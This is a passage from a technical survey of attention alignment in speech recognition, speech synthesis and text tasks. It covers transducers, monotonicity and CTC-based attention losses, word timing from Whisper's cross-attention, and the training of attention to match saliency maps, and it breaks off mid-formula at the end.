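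A transducer has no cross-attention. Its encoder processes the sound, its prediction network processes the symbols written so far, and its joiner combines their outputs into probabilities for the next symbol or a blank. The transducer stays at the same frame when it outputs a symbol and moves to the next frame when it outputs a blank, so it never goes back. As in CTC, training adds up the probabilities of all the paths that produce the correct transcript, but in a transducer each symbol can depend on the earlier ones. Because there are no attention weights from symbols to frames, an attention loss can't be used to train the alignment between them, although the encoder may still use self-attention.

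*An Investigation of Monotonic Transducers for Large-Scale Automatic Speech Recognition* (Moritz, Seide and colleagues, 2022), a study from Meta, gives three reasons why developers had come to prefer transducers: they are accurate even without an external language model, they are designed to transcribe live, and they run efficiently enough to handle a large vocabulary on a phone. *A Review of On-Device Fully Neural End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Algorithms* (Kim, Gowda and colleagues, 2020) compares a transducer with chunkwise attention on a Samsung phone, using the same encoder and similar compression. Chunkwise attention had the lower word error rate, 6.88% against 7.63%, but its delay was longer, averaging 225 milliseconds against 86.5, and varied more.

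A standard transducer may output several symbols at one frame. Occasionally it keeps outputting symbols without ever moving to the next frame, which Moritz and colleagues call runaway hallucination. A stricter version allows at most one symbol per frame. When trained from scratch, it had a word error rate of 8.77% on the harder audiobook test set, against 7.97% for the standard version. Starting from a transducer trained under a looser restriction lowered the stricter version's error rate to 7.78%. With 145,000 hours of training data and the same kind of start, the stricter version had a lower error rate than the looser one on one in-house test set (4.53% against 4.99%) and about the same error rate on the other two.

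### Which designs cope with long recordings?

The YouTube experiment by Chiu and colleagues compared most of these designs, along with two other kinds of ordered attention. Infinite lookback lets the decoder attend to everything before the stopping point, not just a short window. Gaussian attention weights the frames with bell-shaped curves whose centres can only move forward. The table gives word error rates for recordings split only at silences and for the same recordings cut into overlapping 8-second pieces.

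| Chiu and colleagues | Split at silences | 8-second pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| Hard monotonic | 55.6 | 12.8 |
| Chunkwise | 61.8 | 12.6 |
| Infinite lookback | 49.4 | 11.6 |
| Gaussian | 18.8 | 11.8 |
| Transducer | 12.0 | 12.3 |

Hard monotonic attention cannot move backwards, yet its error rate was still 55.6%, so a penalty on backward movement could hardly have done better. Gaussian attention was the only attention model that held up. This may be because its curves depend on the decoder's state and their own previous positions, but not on the content of the frames, so they can't jump to a similar sound elsewhere in the recording. Chiu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

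Segmental attention also works much better than ordinary attention on long inputs. When Zeyer, Schmitt and colleagues joined 20 consecutive utterances at a time, for an average length of 87 seconds, the error rate rose from 14.8% to 72.8% with ordinary attention. With segmental attention, it rose from 15.0% to 22.2%, or from 16.5% to 19.3% in a version with symbols for silence.

The right-hand column of the YouTube table shows the results of a simpler solution. Chiu and colleagues cut the recording into pieces that each overlapped their neighbours by half, transcribed every word twice, and kept the version farther from the edge of its piece. This doubled the computation but lowered the error rate of ordinary attention to 11.7%, slightly better than the transducer on either test, without any constraint on order. Much of the failure on long recordings therefore came from training on short clips.

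## Does a monotonicity loss help a transformer?

Several text tasks also have a nearly monotonic alignment. For example, a word's pronunciation follows the order of its spelling, and so does its transcription into another script. Researchers had improved recurrent networks on such tasks by forcing attention to move forwards, but ordinary transformers then overtook those networks without any constraint on order. *On Biasing Transformer Attention Towards Monotonicity* (Rios, Amrhein et al., 2021) tested whether an auxiliary loss could improve transformers further. There was reason to doubt that it could, because self-attention mixes information across positions. The encoder's vector for one letter may therefore describe much of the word, which may make it less important for the decoder to attend to the letters in order.

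### Mean attended position and the margin

Let āᵢ be the mean attended position for output symbol i. With |X| input symbols and |Y| output symbols, the monotonicity loss is

L = Σᵢ max(0, (āᵢ − āᵢ₊₁ + δ|X|/|Y|) / |X|)

where i runs from 1 to |Y| − 1. When δ is 0, this is the penalty that Chorowski and colleagues gave their speech recogniser in 2014, divided by the length of the input. The division makes a step back over half of a long word cost as much as a step back over half of a short one.

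The margin δ sets how far attention must advance at each step to avoid a penalty. Suppose a network turns ten letters into five sounds, so an even pace is two letters per sound. If the mean position of attention moves back from 4.0 to 3.5, the loss at δ = 0 is 0.05. If it moves forward from 4.0 to 4.5, the loss is 0 at δ = 0 and also at δ = 0.1, which requires an advance of only 0.2 letters. For the same forward step, the loss is 0.15 at δ = 1, which requires an advance of two letters and so almost forces attention to follow the diagonal.

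Training computes the monotonicity loss for each cross-attention head separately and averages the results, or applies it only to chosen heads. Unlike hard monotonic attention, the loss still lets attention move backward if this lowers the task loss by more than it raises the monotonicity penalty.

### Results on four text tasks

Rios and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers on four tasks. The first was to predict the pronunciation of English words. The second was morphological inflection, which means producing a form such as "uses" from "use" and a list of grammatical tags. It covered 51 languages, with 1,000 training examples per language in the medium-resource version and usually 10,000 in the high-resource version. The third was transliteration between 11 pairs of scripts. The fourth was dialect normalisation, which meant rewriting Swiss German sentences in standard German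 and occasionally required a change of word order.

The table gives averages and standard deviations over three random seeds. The loss had a weight λ of 0.1 and applied to all cross-attention heads in the transformers. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations.

| Task | Recurrent | Recurrent + loss | Transformer | Transformer + loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation, % of words wrong | 28.76 ± 0.73 | 28.55 ± 0.18 | 27.79 ± 0.24 | 27.99 ± 0.60 |
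| Inflection, high-resource, % correct | 94.97 ± 0.06 | 94.63 ± 0.01 | 95.05 ± 0.03 | 94.98 ± 0.07 |
| Inflection, medium-resource, % correct | 78.15 ± 0.24 | 74.11 ± 0.35 | 81.33 ± 0.02 | 81.02 ± 0.17 |
| Transliteration, % correct | 39.53 ± 0.56 | 40.03 ± 0.39 | 42.08 ± 0.55 | 41.32 ± 0.53 |
| Dialect normalisation, BLEU | 33.41 ± 0.39 | 33.29 ± 0.23 | 32.83 ± 0.20 | 32.17 ± 0.78 |

The loss made attention much more orderly. On high-resource inflection, the share of the transformer's steps that moved forward by at least the margin rose from 58.1% to 87.5%. The loss itself fell from 1.34 to 0.00045, so the remaining violations were tiny. But accuracy hardly changed, from 95.05 to 94.98. On every task, the transformer did slightly worse with the loss, though most differences were no larger than the variation between seeds.

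The evidence is weak for the larger gains that the paper's abstract describes for recurrent networks. The gains were 0.21 points on pronunciation, at the best margin, and 0.50 on transliteration, both within one standard deviation of the baseline. The largest effect in the study is a four-point drop on medium-resource inflection with a recurrent network, which the paper does not explain. On that task, switching to an unconstrained transformer raised accuracy by 3.2 points.

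Constraining only one head per layer worked better on some tasks. Accuracy on medium-resource inflection rose to 81.67, compared with 81.33 without the loss and 81.02 with all heads constrained. The gain is small but larger than the variation between seeds. The error rate on pronunciation was essentially unchanged, at 27.70% compared with 27.79%. On high-resource inflection and transliteration, the one-head model matched the baseline on finer measures (edit distance and an F-score over characters). On dialect normalisation, however, BLEU fell to 31.55, lower than with all heads constrained, although the difference between the two constrained models could be due to chance.

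### How the loss fails

When Rios and colleagues trained transformers on inflection with δ = 0, attention collapsed to the same input position at every step. The loss, like the 2014 penalty, is zero for such attention, so it counts as perfectly monotonic. Setting δ to 0.1 penalized attention that stayed in place and solved the problem, so the inflection results for transformers use that margin.

Attention dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, caused a similar collapse. It sets randomly chosen attention weights to zero during training. Suppose attention is split equally between positions 4 and 6 at one step and between 5 and 7 at the next, so its mean position moves forward from 5 to 6. If dropout removes position 4 at the first step and 7 at the second, the remaining weight moves back from 6 to 5, and the loss penalizes a step that was in order. The network can avoid most of these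 false penalties by keeping its attention on the first or last position throughout. The remedy was DropHead, which drops whole heads at random and leaves the weights within each head intact.

With a large λ, the loss also made all heads attend to the same position, so a layer could no longer collect information from several places at once. Rios and colleagues suspect that this is why constraining every head does harm. When they constrained only one head per layer on the pronunciation task, the unconstrained heads became slightly less monotonic than in the baseline (75.1% of steps without a backward move, down from 77.0%), which may mean that the heads took on different roles. The poor one-head result on dialect normalisation doesn't fit this explanation.

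In that task, the correct alignment is sometimes out of order. In a sentence meaning "but it was meant as compliment", the German word for "was" comes early, but the Swiss German word that determines its tense is the last one before the full stop. When the unconstrained transformer produced that German word, its attention was correctly highest near the end of the source sentence. With the loss on all heads, attention followed the diagonal and missed the correct link, so the heat map looked tidier but showed the wrong alignment.

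Even on this task, increasing λ could cut the monotonicity loss by a factor of 10 to 20 while BLEU stayed stable or improved slightly. At larger values of λ, BLEU dropped sharply.

### Guided attention in speech synthesis

Text-to-speech is the reverse of speech recognition, so cross-attention links each frame of sound to the letters it should represent. The voice skips words if attention jumps ahead and repeats them if attention moves back.

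In at least one synthesiser, T5Gemma-TTS, the spoken words depend on cross-attention to the text. *SpeechSplice* (2026) replaced the encoder's vectors for one item in the text, such as a name, and the sound changed greatly in English, Japanese and Chinese. When cross-attention to that item's positions was also blocked, the replacement made almost no difference.

Tachibana, Uenoyama and Aihara (2017), in *Efficiently Trainable Text-to-Speech System Based on Deep Convolutional Networks with Guided Attention*, introduced a loss based on the assumption that a voice moves through a text at a nearly constant speed. For letter n of N and frame t of T, it multiplies the attention weight by

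W = 1 − exp(−(n/N − t/T)² / 2g²)

and averages over all letters and frames, with g = 0.2. On the diagonal W is 0. It is 0.39 when attention is off by a fifth of the text and 0.96 when it is off by half. Attention that stayed on the first letter for the whole recording would incur an average W of about 0.75, so this loss doesn't reward the collapse that the 2021 loss allows.

With guided attention, a convolutional speech synthesiser trained on 24 hours of one speaker learned roughly correct attention after about 5,000 training steps. Without it, the network needed about 50,000 steps, and the attention was still vague. Tachibana and colleagues did not measure whether the loss reduced skipped or repeated words. Their trained system still made both errors, and they added a rule at synthesis time that forces attention one letter forward whenever it jumps too far.

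Transformers made it harder to align speech with text. *MultiSpeech* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2020) explains that parallel training prevents a transformer from using its previous attention weights to choose the next ones, as recurrent synthesisers do. Neighbouring frames also sound so similar that the decoder can copy the last frame and ignore the text. The system therefore combined a diagonal loss and an attention window with two changes to the network. Removing the loss and the window reduced the share of attention near the diagonal from 0.694 to 0.502, but lowered listeners' ratings only from 3.65 to 3.59 out of 5, well within the margin of error. Removing the change that discourages copying lowered the rating to 3.36, and removing the change that preserves position information lowered it to 3.08.

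A loss may be necessary even when the mechanism already guarantees order. *JDI-T* (2020) trained a speech synthesiser that considered only monotonic paths, but training often failed to find any valid alignment until it added a guided attention loss. *A Comparative Study on Transformer vs RNN in Speech Applications* (2019) applied this loss to only two heads in each of two layers of its synthesiser, because only certain heads become diagonal on their own.

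### Alignment training in language-model-based synthesis

Many newer speech synthesisers work like language models. A separate program called a codec turns sound into a sequence of tokens, and a transformer predicts these one after another. The voices sound natural, but they skip, repeat or invent words, errors called hallucinations.

*Improving Robustness of LLM-based Speech Synthesis by Learning Monotonic Alignment* (Neekhara, Hussain et al., 2024) applies CTC, a speech recognition method that sums the probabilities of all in-order paths, directly to the attention weights. At each audio step, the weights over the text tokens serve as the label probabilities, and the required sequence is 1, 2, 3 and so on to the last token. Suppose there are three audio steps and two text tokens, with weights of (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and no CTC blank label. Two paths visit both tokens in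 order, 1-1-2 with probability 0.432 and 1-2-2 with probability 0.288. These sum to 0.72, so the loss is −log 0.72, or about 0.33. The loss would be infinite if all the attention stayed on the first token or if attention skipped a token completely, because every valid path would have probability zero. The 2021 loss at δ = 0 penalises neither case.

Early in training, the network also multiplied its attention scores by a prior, a fixed pattern with high values near the diagonal. It used the full prior for the first 8,000 of 250,000 steps and phased it out by step 15,000. Without the prior, the loss made attention monotonic, but attention did not match the sound to the text and the system produced no speech.

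The next table shows error rates on 100 difficult texts, as measured by a speech recogniser that transcribed the output.

| Training | Words wrong, % | Characters wrong, % | Characters omitted, % | Characters added, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15.05 | 9.03 | 4.19 | 3.3 |
| Prior | 13.04 | 7.27 | 2.61 | 3.5 |
| Prior and loss | 9.22 | 3.92 | 1.82 | 1.2 |

The prior reduced omissions, but only the loss reduced additions, which include repeated words. On ordinary sentences, the share of wrong words fell from 6.74% to 4.68% with the prior and to 3.91% with both the prior and the loss. Applying the loss to all heads instead of two per layer made no significant difference, unlike in the text tasks.

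NVIDIA, where this work was done, kept the method for later systems. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025) used the same prior and loss in *Koel-TTS*, which still had a word error rate of 4.02%. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two of its own outputs, lowered the rate to 1.90%. Classifier-free guidance, used instead of preference training, lowered it to 1.37% by amplifying the difference between the model's predictions with and without the text. The researchers did not test how much the alignment loss contributed. The system is now called *Magpie-TTS*, and its documentation advises developers to switch off both the loss and the prior during one form of reinforcement learning because they can interfere with it.

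*MagpieTTS-LF* (Ghosh, Li and colleagues, 2026) later extended the system to passages of three to four minutes by adding a soft prior while the model generates speech. Its word error rate was 2.5%, against 4.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment training.

Other synthesisers have only a decoder, which processes text and sound as one sequence and so has no cross-attention, but a few self-attention heads still learn to follow the text. In CosyVoice2, these heads are mostly in two of the 24 layers. *Eliminating Stability Hallucinations in LLM-based TTS Models via Attention Guidance* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) reserves half the heads in those layers for attending to the text. For each recording, an algorithm considers paths through the attention weights that move by zero or one text token per step, and finds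 the one with the largest total weight. The loss then raises the weights along that path.

On two sets of difficult Mandarin texts, reserving heads and adding the loss lowered the error rate from 13.57% to 11.47% and from 10.24% to 8.66%. Reserving the heads without the loss did not help (13.92% and 10.39%), so the improvement came from the loss. On common texts, the rates fell from 1.94% to 1.76% and from 4.09% to 3.64%. A second method did better on the difficult texts, at 9.98% and 6.66%. It used the trained model's attention to train a new model to predict which text token it was speaking and how far through the text it was.

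### When sharper attention does not help

In *AlignDPO*, Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result for alignment losses. They added a CTC loss to the three attention heads that already followed the text best in a decoder-only synthesiser. In ordinary supervised training, an automatic detector flagged 28.61% of recordings for hallucinations with the loss and 29.75% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They call the resulting attention "confidently misaligned" because it put nearly all its weight on one token at a time, about as sharply as in any of their models, but often on the wrong token.

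Adding the same kind of loss to preference training helped. The share of outputs flagged by the hallucination detector fell from 15.01% to 11.33%, and severe cases fell from 1.42% to 0.57%. About half of the detector's flags were false alarms, but human listeners also heard fewer hallucinations with the loss. They heard them in 24 of 53 recordings from the original model, 10 with preference training alone and 5 with both.

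Supervised training, unlike preference training, always gives the model a correct recording up to the current moment. When the model speaks, it continues from its own output, including its mistakes, so an alignment learned on correct recordings may fail. Preference training uses the model's own recordings, and Zhou and colleagues applied the loss only to the better one of each pair. When they applied it to both, the benefit disappeared on long and difficult texts. The weight λ also differed. It was 1 in supervised training and 0.1 in preference training, where weights of 0.1 to 0.3 gave the best results. The supervised version may therefore have failed partly because the weight was too high.

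Developers can also intervene while the model is speaking. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* that Qwen3-TTS has attention heads that follow the text but lose their place in long passages. When they took the worst of ten attempts at each text, the word error rate averaged 5.4% for texts below 500 words and 35.2% for texts of 1,500 words or more. Forcing these heads to stay in order at every step lowered the long-text rate to 11.5%, but it raised the rate for texts of 500 to 1,000 words from 6.5% to 9.3% because it disrupted speech that had been correct. A method that monitors the heads, goes back when they lose their place and constrains them only while it repairs the error lowered the long-text rate to 3.4% and left the short-text rate unchanged.

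### Why the results differ by task

Whether a monotonicity loss helps depends largely on whether the unconstrained model loses its place in the input. In the pronunciation task, words had at most 20 letters, and working out which sound a letter makes is presumably harder than working out which letter comes next. The synthesiser of Neekhara and colleagues has many more chances to lose its place, because it may take up to 1,536 steps to speak a text, often stays on one token for several steps, and may meet the same word several times. The CosyVoice2 results fit this explanation, since error rates fell by about 15% on difficult texts and about 10% on common ones.

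Attention to the wrong position may also do less damage in a short word. If each encoder vector describes much of the word, a decoder can find what it needs at almost any position, which would explain why inflection accuracy changed so little when attention changed so much. A vector for one token in a long paragraph can't describe the whole paragraph. The order is also more reliable in speech, because a person reading a text aloud says the words in the order they're written, while translating a Swiss German sentence into standard German may require reordering.

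The losses also differ. The 2021 loss compares each mean position with the next and allows attention to skip input, while the CTC loss requires attention to visit every token in turn. This probably partly explains the better results in speech, but it can't be the whole reason. The path in the CosyVoice2 loss may start at any token and stay there, so collapsed attention would satisfy that loss too, yet the error rates fell. Presumably the task prevented the collapse, since a synthesiser that never moves through the text cannot say the right words. Testing the CTC loss on inflection, or the 2021 loss in speech synthesis, would show how much depends on the loss and how much on the task.

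## Does ordered attention show what a speech recogniser listened to?

Developers of speech recognisers constrained attention to move forward through the recording so that the systems would make fewer errors. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, cite these monotonic constraints as a precedent for training attention to agree with saliency maps to make attention easier to interpret. Each word occupies a stretch of the recording, so researchers can compare the attention for a word with the time when the speaker said it, a check that most tasks don't allow.

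### Reading word times from attention

The reference times usually come from forced alignment. A program takes the recording and its correct transcript, looks up how each word is pronounced, and divides the recording to best fit those sounds in order. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, measured the widely used Montreal Forced Aligner against reference word boundaries. Its average error was 19 milliseconds on read sentences from TIMIT but 142 milliseconds on stuttered and hesitant speech, where people's pronunciations differ from those in the dictionary. Some published scores therefore compare attention with another program's estimate. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, note that earlier studies mistook the automatic word times supplied with AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, for manual ones.

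Most of this research uses Whisper, an encoder-decoder transformer that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio. To estimate when each word was spoken, developers average the cross-attention weights of selected heads, then use dynamic time warping to find the path that collects the most weight without going back in time.

In a simplified example with three frames, suppose the attention weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for "good" and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for "morning". Giving "good" the first two frames and "morning" the third gives a total of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.6. Moving the boundary one frame earlier gives only 1.5, so the boundary goes after frame 2. If the weights for "morning" were (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the totals would be 1.3 and 1.1, and the boundary would stay in the same place. The path is always in order, even when the attention is not, so the word time would still be right with half of the attention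 for "morning" on the first frame.

Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (*CrisperWhisper*, 2024) traced many timing errors to Whisper's vocabulary. Most of its tokens begin with a space, so the pause before a word counts as part of the word. They made the space a separate token and fine-tuned the model to write down every "uh" and false start. On 200 synthetic recordings with hand-marked times, the F1 score for word timing rose from 74.7 to 84.7, where a word was correct if its start and end were within 200 milliseconds of the reference. The word error rate on AMI fell from 16.82% to 9.72%, largely because the reference transcripts include hesitations that Whisper tends to leave out. Accuracy on read speech did not get worse.

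### Training attention on word times

The 2024 experiments did not train attention directly, but the released version of nyra labs' *CrisperWhisper* adds an auxiliary loss for this purpose. For each token, the target g is 1 in the frames where the speaker is saying the word and 0 elsewhere, with a short ramp at each end. If a is the vector of attention weights, then

timing loss = 1 − (a · g) / (‖a‖ ‖g‖)

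averaged over tokens and over the 15 heads that had aligned best on TIMIT. Take a word that lasts four frames, and ignore the ramps. Attention spread evenly over those frames has a loss of 0. The loss is 0.5 if attention is spread evenly over 16 frames that include the word, and also 0.5 if it is all on one of the word's four frames. Attention entirely outside the word has a loss of 1, whether it misses by one frame or by ten seconds.

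With a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, the trained model's F1 score on TIMIT was 0.69, against 0.54 for Whisper large-v3. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, the scores were 0.80 and 0.48. The average word error rate over nine test sets was 6.66%, against 7.7%. These gains reflect the combined effect of the new vocabulary, the verbatim training data and the loss. nyra labs also drew training data for the loss from TIMIT and Common Voice.

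For the 2026 successor, Wagner and colleagues computed the loss on the average of ten heads, so that individual heads could cover different parts of a word, and weighted the loss by λ = 0.2. After training, they sharpened the attention by cubing each attention weight and rescaling, which turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into about (0.89, 0.11, 0.00). The table shows the average word-boundary error in milliseconds.

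| Wagner and colleagues (2026) | Read English | Disfluent English | Read German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 203 | 568 | 218 |
| Whisper, sharpened | 197 | 944 | 222 |
| Loss on each head, sharpened | 45 | 119 | 56 |
| Loss on the average | 49 | 141 | 60 |
| Loss on the average, sharpened | 36 | 102 | 55 |
| Montreal Forced Aligner | 19 | 142 | – |

The improvement carried over to German, although the timing data were all English. On disfluent speech, the trained attention was more accurate than the forced aligner. Sharpening made the untrained attention much worse on this speech, which suggests that its peaks were in the wrong places. The results don't come from attention alone, because the system also detects pauses from the loudness of the recording.

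The word error rate on disfluent English fell from 10.9% to 4.0%, but the recogniser had also learned from paired verbatim and cleaned-up transcripts. Wagner and colleagues did not report an error rate for the same recogniser without the timing loss.

Their untrained baseline also looks too weak. At a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, they reported an F1 score of 0.4% for Whisper on TIMIT, while nyra labs had reported 40% for a larger Whisper with well-chosen heads. The choice of heads matters a great deal. Yeh and colleagues examined all 384 cross-attention heads of Whisper medium without training it further, and found that most were useless for alignment. But when they used the true times to pick the best head for each recording, F1 reached 90.4%, close to the forced aligner's 91.0%. They scored only the end of each word, which is easier. Without the true times, they picked the ten heads with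 the most concentrated weights and reached 80.7%, compared with 41.2% for Whisper's default set.

This method also scored higher than CrisperWhisper's trained heads on the same transcripts (83.3% to 74.0% on TIMIT and 65.3% to 64.9% on AMI), though Yeh and colleagues left out CrisperWhisper's rule for dividing up pauses. Much of what a model learns from a timing loss therefore seems to be in Whisper already, in heads that differ from one recording to the next. The best results need a second pass, in which the decoder receives the finished transcript spelled out letter by letter. The resulting heat map describes that pass, not the computation that produced the transcript.

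Yang and Tang (2022), in *Supervised Attention in Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, tested whether a recogniser needs well-timed attention to be accurate. They trained an LSTM recogniser on newspaper text read aloud, adding to its loss the squared difference between its attention weights and a forced alignment. The phoneme error rate fell from 11.8% to 7.7%. They then replaced the alignment with a deliberately wrong one that divided the recording into equal parts, one per phoneme. This still lowered the error rate to 8.7%.

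Switching off the loss with correct times halfway through training gave an even better result, 7.3%, but attention then drifted further from the true alignment than it had been at the start. So well-timed attention helps a recogniser learn, but the recogniser can be accurate without keeping it.

### Why correct timing is not proof of use

Cross-attention assigns weights to the encoder's vectors, but the encoder can move information from one position to another. *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension* (Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in the Conformer, a transformer encoder with added convolution layers. In 12 of 13 training runs, the encoder reversed the recording, so attention moved steadily from the last position to the first while the decoder wrote the words in the normal order. The reversal happened in one block. There, the output of self-attention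 was much larger than the vector it was added to (average lengths of 60 and 23), so it outweighed each frame's own content.

Reversal never occurred when Schmitt and colleagues added a CTC loss, which requires the encoder's output to be in order. But output can be in order and still be at the wrong time. An encoder that delayed everything by five frames would satisfy a monotonicity loss perfectly. A timing loss would correct the delay, but a vector at the right time can still contain information from the surrounding words.

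In *Focus On The Present*, Chen, Żelasko and Villalba (2020) applied a recogniser's CTC output layer to the vectors its attention heads produced, and found that some heads predicted tokens several places ahead of the one the decoder was writing. We can't tell from such a head's attention weights which sounds determined the current word.

The decoder can also predict a word from the text it has already written. Early in training, it behaves much like a language model. When Schmitt and colleagues forced all attention onto the middle frame of each recording, the loss after the first pass through the data was 6.29, compared with 6.30 for normal attention. Some training methods encourage prediction from context. *Semantic Mask for Transformer based End-to-End Speech Recognition* blanks out the audio of a word so that the network has to fill it in, a method that achieved the best accuracy of its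 time among attention-based recognisers. If somebody says "thank you very much", such a recogniser might write "much" because of the three words before it, even though its attention is exactly on the last word. Blanking out the sound of "much" would then change very little.

Papi and colleagues compared attention with saliency maps. To make the maps, they blanked out random groups of time-frequency elements, 20,000 times per recording, and measured how much the probabilities for each token changed. They had trained all three of their models with CTC losses, the usual way to encourage ordered attention. On English transcription, the correlation between the saliency maps and attention averaged over layers was between 0.58 and 0.63. Correlations for single heads were lower, ranging from −0.02 to 0.52 in the smallest model.

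When Papi and colleagues blanked out the encoder's vectors instead of the audio, the correlation rose to between 0.71 and 0.75. The encoder's mixing therefore explains some of the mismatch, but much of it remains even for the vectors that attention weighs. They treat the correlations as shares of relevance, hence the "half explanation" in their title. That reading is generous, since a correlation of 0.6 means a linear relationship accounts for only 36% of the variance.

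They also removed the highest-ranked parts of the audio in steps and measured how fast the transcript got worse. On a scale where higher is better, attention scored 41.2. A saliency map reduced to one number per time step scored 52.9, and the full map, which also distinguishes frequencies, scored 91.3. Attention cannot match the full map because it has no weights for separate frequencies, but it also scored lower than the reduced map, which has the same resolution. Attention is much faster to compute, though. The smallest model took two and a half minutes to transcribe about three hours of English and produce the attention weights, while the saliency maps took 27 hours.

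### Tracing words back with gradients

Gradients take less computation and can trace each token back through the encoder to the input. Schmitt and colleagues computed how sensitive the probability of each token was to each input frame. In the reversed recogniser, the gradients ran in the correct direction even though the attention ran backwards. Word boundaries taken from the gradients were off by 72 milliseconds on average, compared with 56 for a recogniser with a normal encoder and 83 for a CTC model with the same vocabulary.

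The benefit depends on following the gradient all the way to the audio. Yeh and colleagues followed it only to the encoder's output and got an F1 score of 63.2% on TIMIT, no better than the 64.0% from averaging the attention in the upper half of the decoder. Gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight, has the same limitation if it uses only cross-attention. It removes weights with little influence on the word but can't show where the encoder got its information.

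*Listening with Attention* (2026) proposes a map that includes the encoder's layers. The method favours heads with concentrated attention and combines layers by rollout. It then removes the highlighted audio to see whether the word becomes less likely. This tests whether the recogniser used that audio, whereas a timing score only tests whether the map highlights the right part of the recording.

### Invented text on silence and noise

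Whisper sometimes outputs fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports a rate of 61.9% on silence for the large-v3 model. Ordered attention might tie the decoder more closely to the sound, but no published experiment appears to have tested this by training the same recogniser with and without a monotonicity or timing loss and counting the text it produces on silence.

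Such a loss might not help much. The timing loss has a target only where somebody says a word, so a silent recording with an empty transcript contributes nothing to it. An invented sentence can also have perfectly ordered attention, because the weights for each token must sum to 1 even if the recording is silent.

Comparing types of recogniser gives more encouraging evidence. In *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-domain Utterances* (2020), recognisers with attention often produced more than 500 characters for five seconds of unfamiliar audio. A hidden Markov hybrid, which has to move through the recording frame by frame, did not do this when trained on the same data. But a CTC model with self-attention did, though less, so ordered output alone did not prevent the problem.

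CrisperWhisper, a 2024 model, provides indirect evidence. Wagner and colleagues tested it on recordings that had caused the original Whisper to invent text. The speakers had aphasia, a language disorder. CrisperWhisper invented no harmful text, but it got stuck repeating itself on 10 recordings. Deleting every token shorter than 50 milliseconds removed the repetitions, so accurate word times were useful as a filter. However, this version was trained without an attention loss, and its training data included samples of pure noise with empty transcripts.

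*Listen Like a Teacher* (2025) comes closer to attention regularisation. It trains a student model on noisy audio to match the attention of a teacher model given the clean version. The student produced less invented text and had lower word error rates on noisy speech, but the attention loss may not be responsible, because the method also changes the encoder and trains the student to match the teacher's representations of meaning.

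Other experiments suggest that cross-attention is the wrong place to intervene. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) switched off, one at a time, the decoder's self-attention heads, which process the text written so far. Switching off one particular head reduced invented text on city noises by more than 30%, while switching off any of 12 others increased it. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, fine-tuning lowered the rate of invented text on silence from 61.9% to 2.4%, and the model also recovered more of the phrases people had spoken. Small trainable additions to the attention layers alone did not stop Whisper from inventing text, whatever their size. Additions to both the attention and feed-forward layers did, with a quarter of the parameters.

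## How is attention trained to match a computed saliency map?

In speech recognition, developers can train attention on a known order or known word times. Most text classification tasks have neither, but a program can compute a saliency map for any text, so no annotator has to supply the target. The map can come from a keyword algorithm that scores the words before training, or from an attribution method applied to the network during training.

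### The loss and its gradient

Attention weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the target must have the same form. Saliency scores can be negative, so a developer can take absolute values or set negative scores to zero, then divide by the total. Scores of 2, −1 and 1 become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) with the first method and (0.67, 0, 0.33) with the second. Only the first method trains the model to attend to words that count against the predicted class.

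A common measure of the distance between target t and attention α is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(t ‖ α) = Σᵢ tᵢ log(tᵢ / αᵢ)

Suppose attention over three words is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the target is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The three terms of the divergence are about −0.25, 0.88 and 0, which sum to 0.63 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The gradient with respect to word i's pre-softmax score is αᵢ − tᵢ. In this example the gradient is (0.5, −0.5, 0), so training lowers the first score, raises the second and leaves the third unchanged.

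Other distances give different gradients, especially when attention puts most of its weight on the wrong positions. The table shows the gradients on the scores for the example and for a more extreme mismatch.

| Distance | Attention (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), target (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | Attention (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), target (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| KL(t ‖ α) | (0.50, −0.50, 0) | (0.97, −0.97, 0) |
| KL(α ‖ t) | (0.44, −0.38, −0.06) | (0.13, −0.09, −0.04) |
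| Squared error | (0.35, −0.30, −0.05) | (0.06, −0.04, −0.02) |

With the last two distances, the gradient on each score contains that word's current attention weight as a factor, so training is slow to raise the score of a word that wrongly gets almost no attention.

*Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer* (Qiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) added an attention head to an image classifier and trained it to match the classifier's own last-layer attention. The paper used a different kind of distance, maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two collections of maps. Swapping two images' targets within a collection would not change the loss, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that any one image's map matches its target.

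In a transformer, the developer must also choose which attention heads to train. A loss on the heads' average attention still allows individual heads to differ. For example, if one head puts all its attention on the first of two words and another puts all of it on the second, their average exactly matches a target of (0.5, 0.5).

When the saliency map depends on the network's own parameters, training can reduce the loss by moving attention towards the map or by moving the map towards attention. A stop-gradient prevents the second by treating the map as a constant when computing each update.

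### Word salience computed from the text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, took their target from TextRank, a keyword algorithm that needs neither labels nor a trained network. It draws a graph of each text in which every word piece is a node, and links the pieces that occur within a window of four words. It then updates the score σᵢ of each node from the scores of its neighbours j:

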